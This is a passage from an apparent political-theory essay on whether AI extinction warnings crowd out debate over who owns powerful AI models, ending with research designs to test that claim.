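The proposal that best fits the post-political description came two months later. On 30 November, in a speech titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Ownership is not among the four headings, and it is hard to imagine a government openly defending the opposite of any of them.

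According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. There is a practical case for this order, since the most powerful models come from abroad and a British law could do little about how foreign companies train them. But a bill would make parties in the House of Commons vote on particular duties and penalties, and the compact postpones that vote. Burnham is also asking for a consensus that does not yet exist. The United States belongs to the G20, and its president rejected the whole idea in September.

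### Conflict over safety, quiet over ownership

The fourth claim is therefore false if it means that leaders agree. Mouffe's followers could defend a narrower version, in which leaders fight over safety and speed but agree on private ownership. Swyngedouw used the same defence for the carbon market, and like him, they would have to say in advance what would count as a real dispute. A reasonable standard would be a large party that campaigns on a plan to change who owns or directs the most powerful models, whether through public ownership, the break-up of companies or binding rights for workers. Vance's remark about a hyper-monopolist does not meet this standard because no programme followed. By this standard, the disputes of 2026 do not refute the narrower version.

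Rancière's test is whether people who did not count before are now being heard. Presidents, executives, donors and campaign groups did most of the arguing, and all of them counted already. The contract workers in the AI Safety Board example would have found it no easier to get a hearing in November 2026 than before the warnings began.

Nothing in this record shows that the warning kept ownership out of the dispute. American parties seldom question private ownership in other industries either, and the message test suggests that inequality is a weak theme even when people hear it directly. The warning may also have fed conflict over control. Conservatives began to talk about monopoly partly because they distrusted the warning, Aguirre demanded licences and criminal liability because he believed it, and researchers who left AI companies over safety also objected to private companies deciding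 alone. The record is therefore compatible with the warning suppressing conflict over control, having little effect on it, or feeding it.

### Data that would separate the three readings

Researchers could collect speeches, bills and hearings on AI from several legislatures since 2022 and record whether each mentions extinction and whether it mentions ownership or concentrated power. They would have to decide beforehand whether to measure the number of mentions or their share of the total, because the two can support opposite conclusions. Suppose ownership comes up in 20 of 100 speeches before a wave of extinction warnings and in 30 of 300 afterwards. Its share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent, which suggests crowding out, but more speeches mention it than before.

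They would also need a comparison, because the share could have fallen anyway. If it fell by 10 percentage points in countries where the warnings received wide coverage and by 8 points in countries where they received little, the warnings would account for about 2 points at most, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A fall of 10 points in the first group and none in the second would suggest that the warnings suppress conflict. A rise in the first group alone would suggest that they intensify it.

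To study the data centre votes, interviewers could ask residents of towns that voted, and of similar towns that did not, to explain their views on data centres before suggesting any reasons. A better test would be to send randomly chosen households a leaflet about electricity bills, one about extinction, both or neither, and then record who comes to a planning meeting. If people who received both leaflets were less likely to come than people who received only the one about bills, the extinction warning would be weakening opposition.

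Hoes and Gilardi's design could test the second claim among the public with only a few new questions. After reading the headlines, participants could divide ten days of hearings between loss of control, jobs and ownership, and say who should own the most powerful models. Half of the extinction headlines could mention only AI, as the 2023 statement did, and the other half could name the companies building it. If only the headlines that mentioned AI alone reduced the days given to ownership, campaigners could avoid the effect by naming the companies in their warning. Legislators and their staff would have to answer the same questions, because they schedule the hearings.
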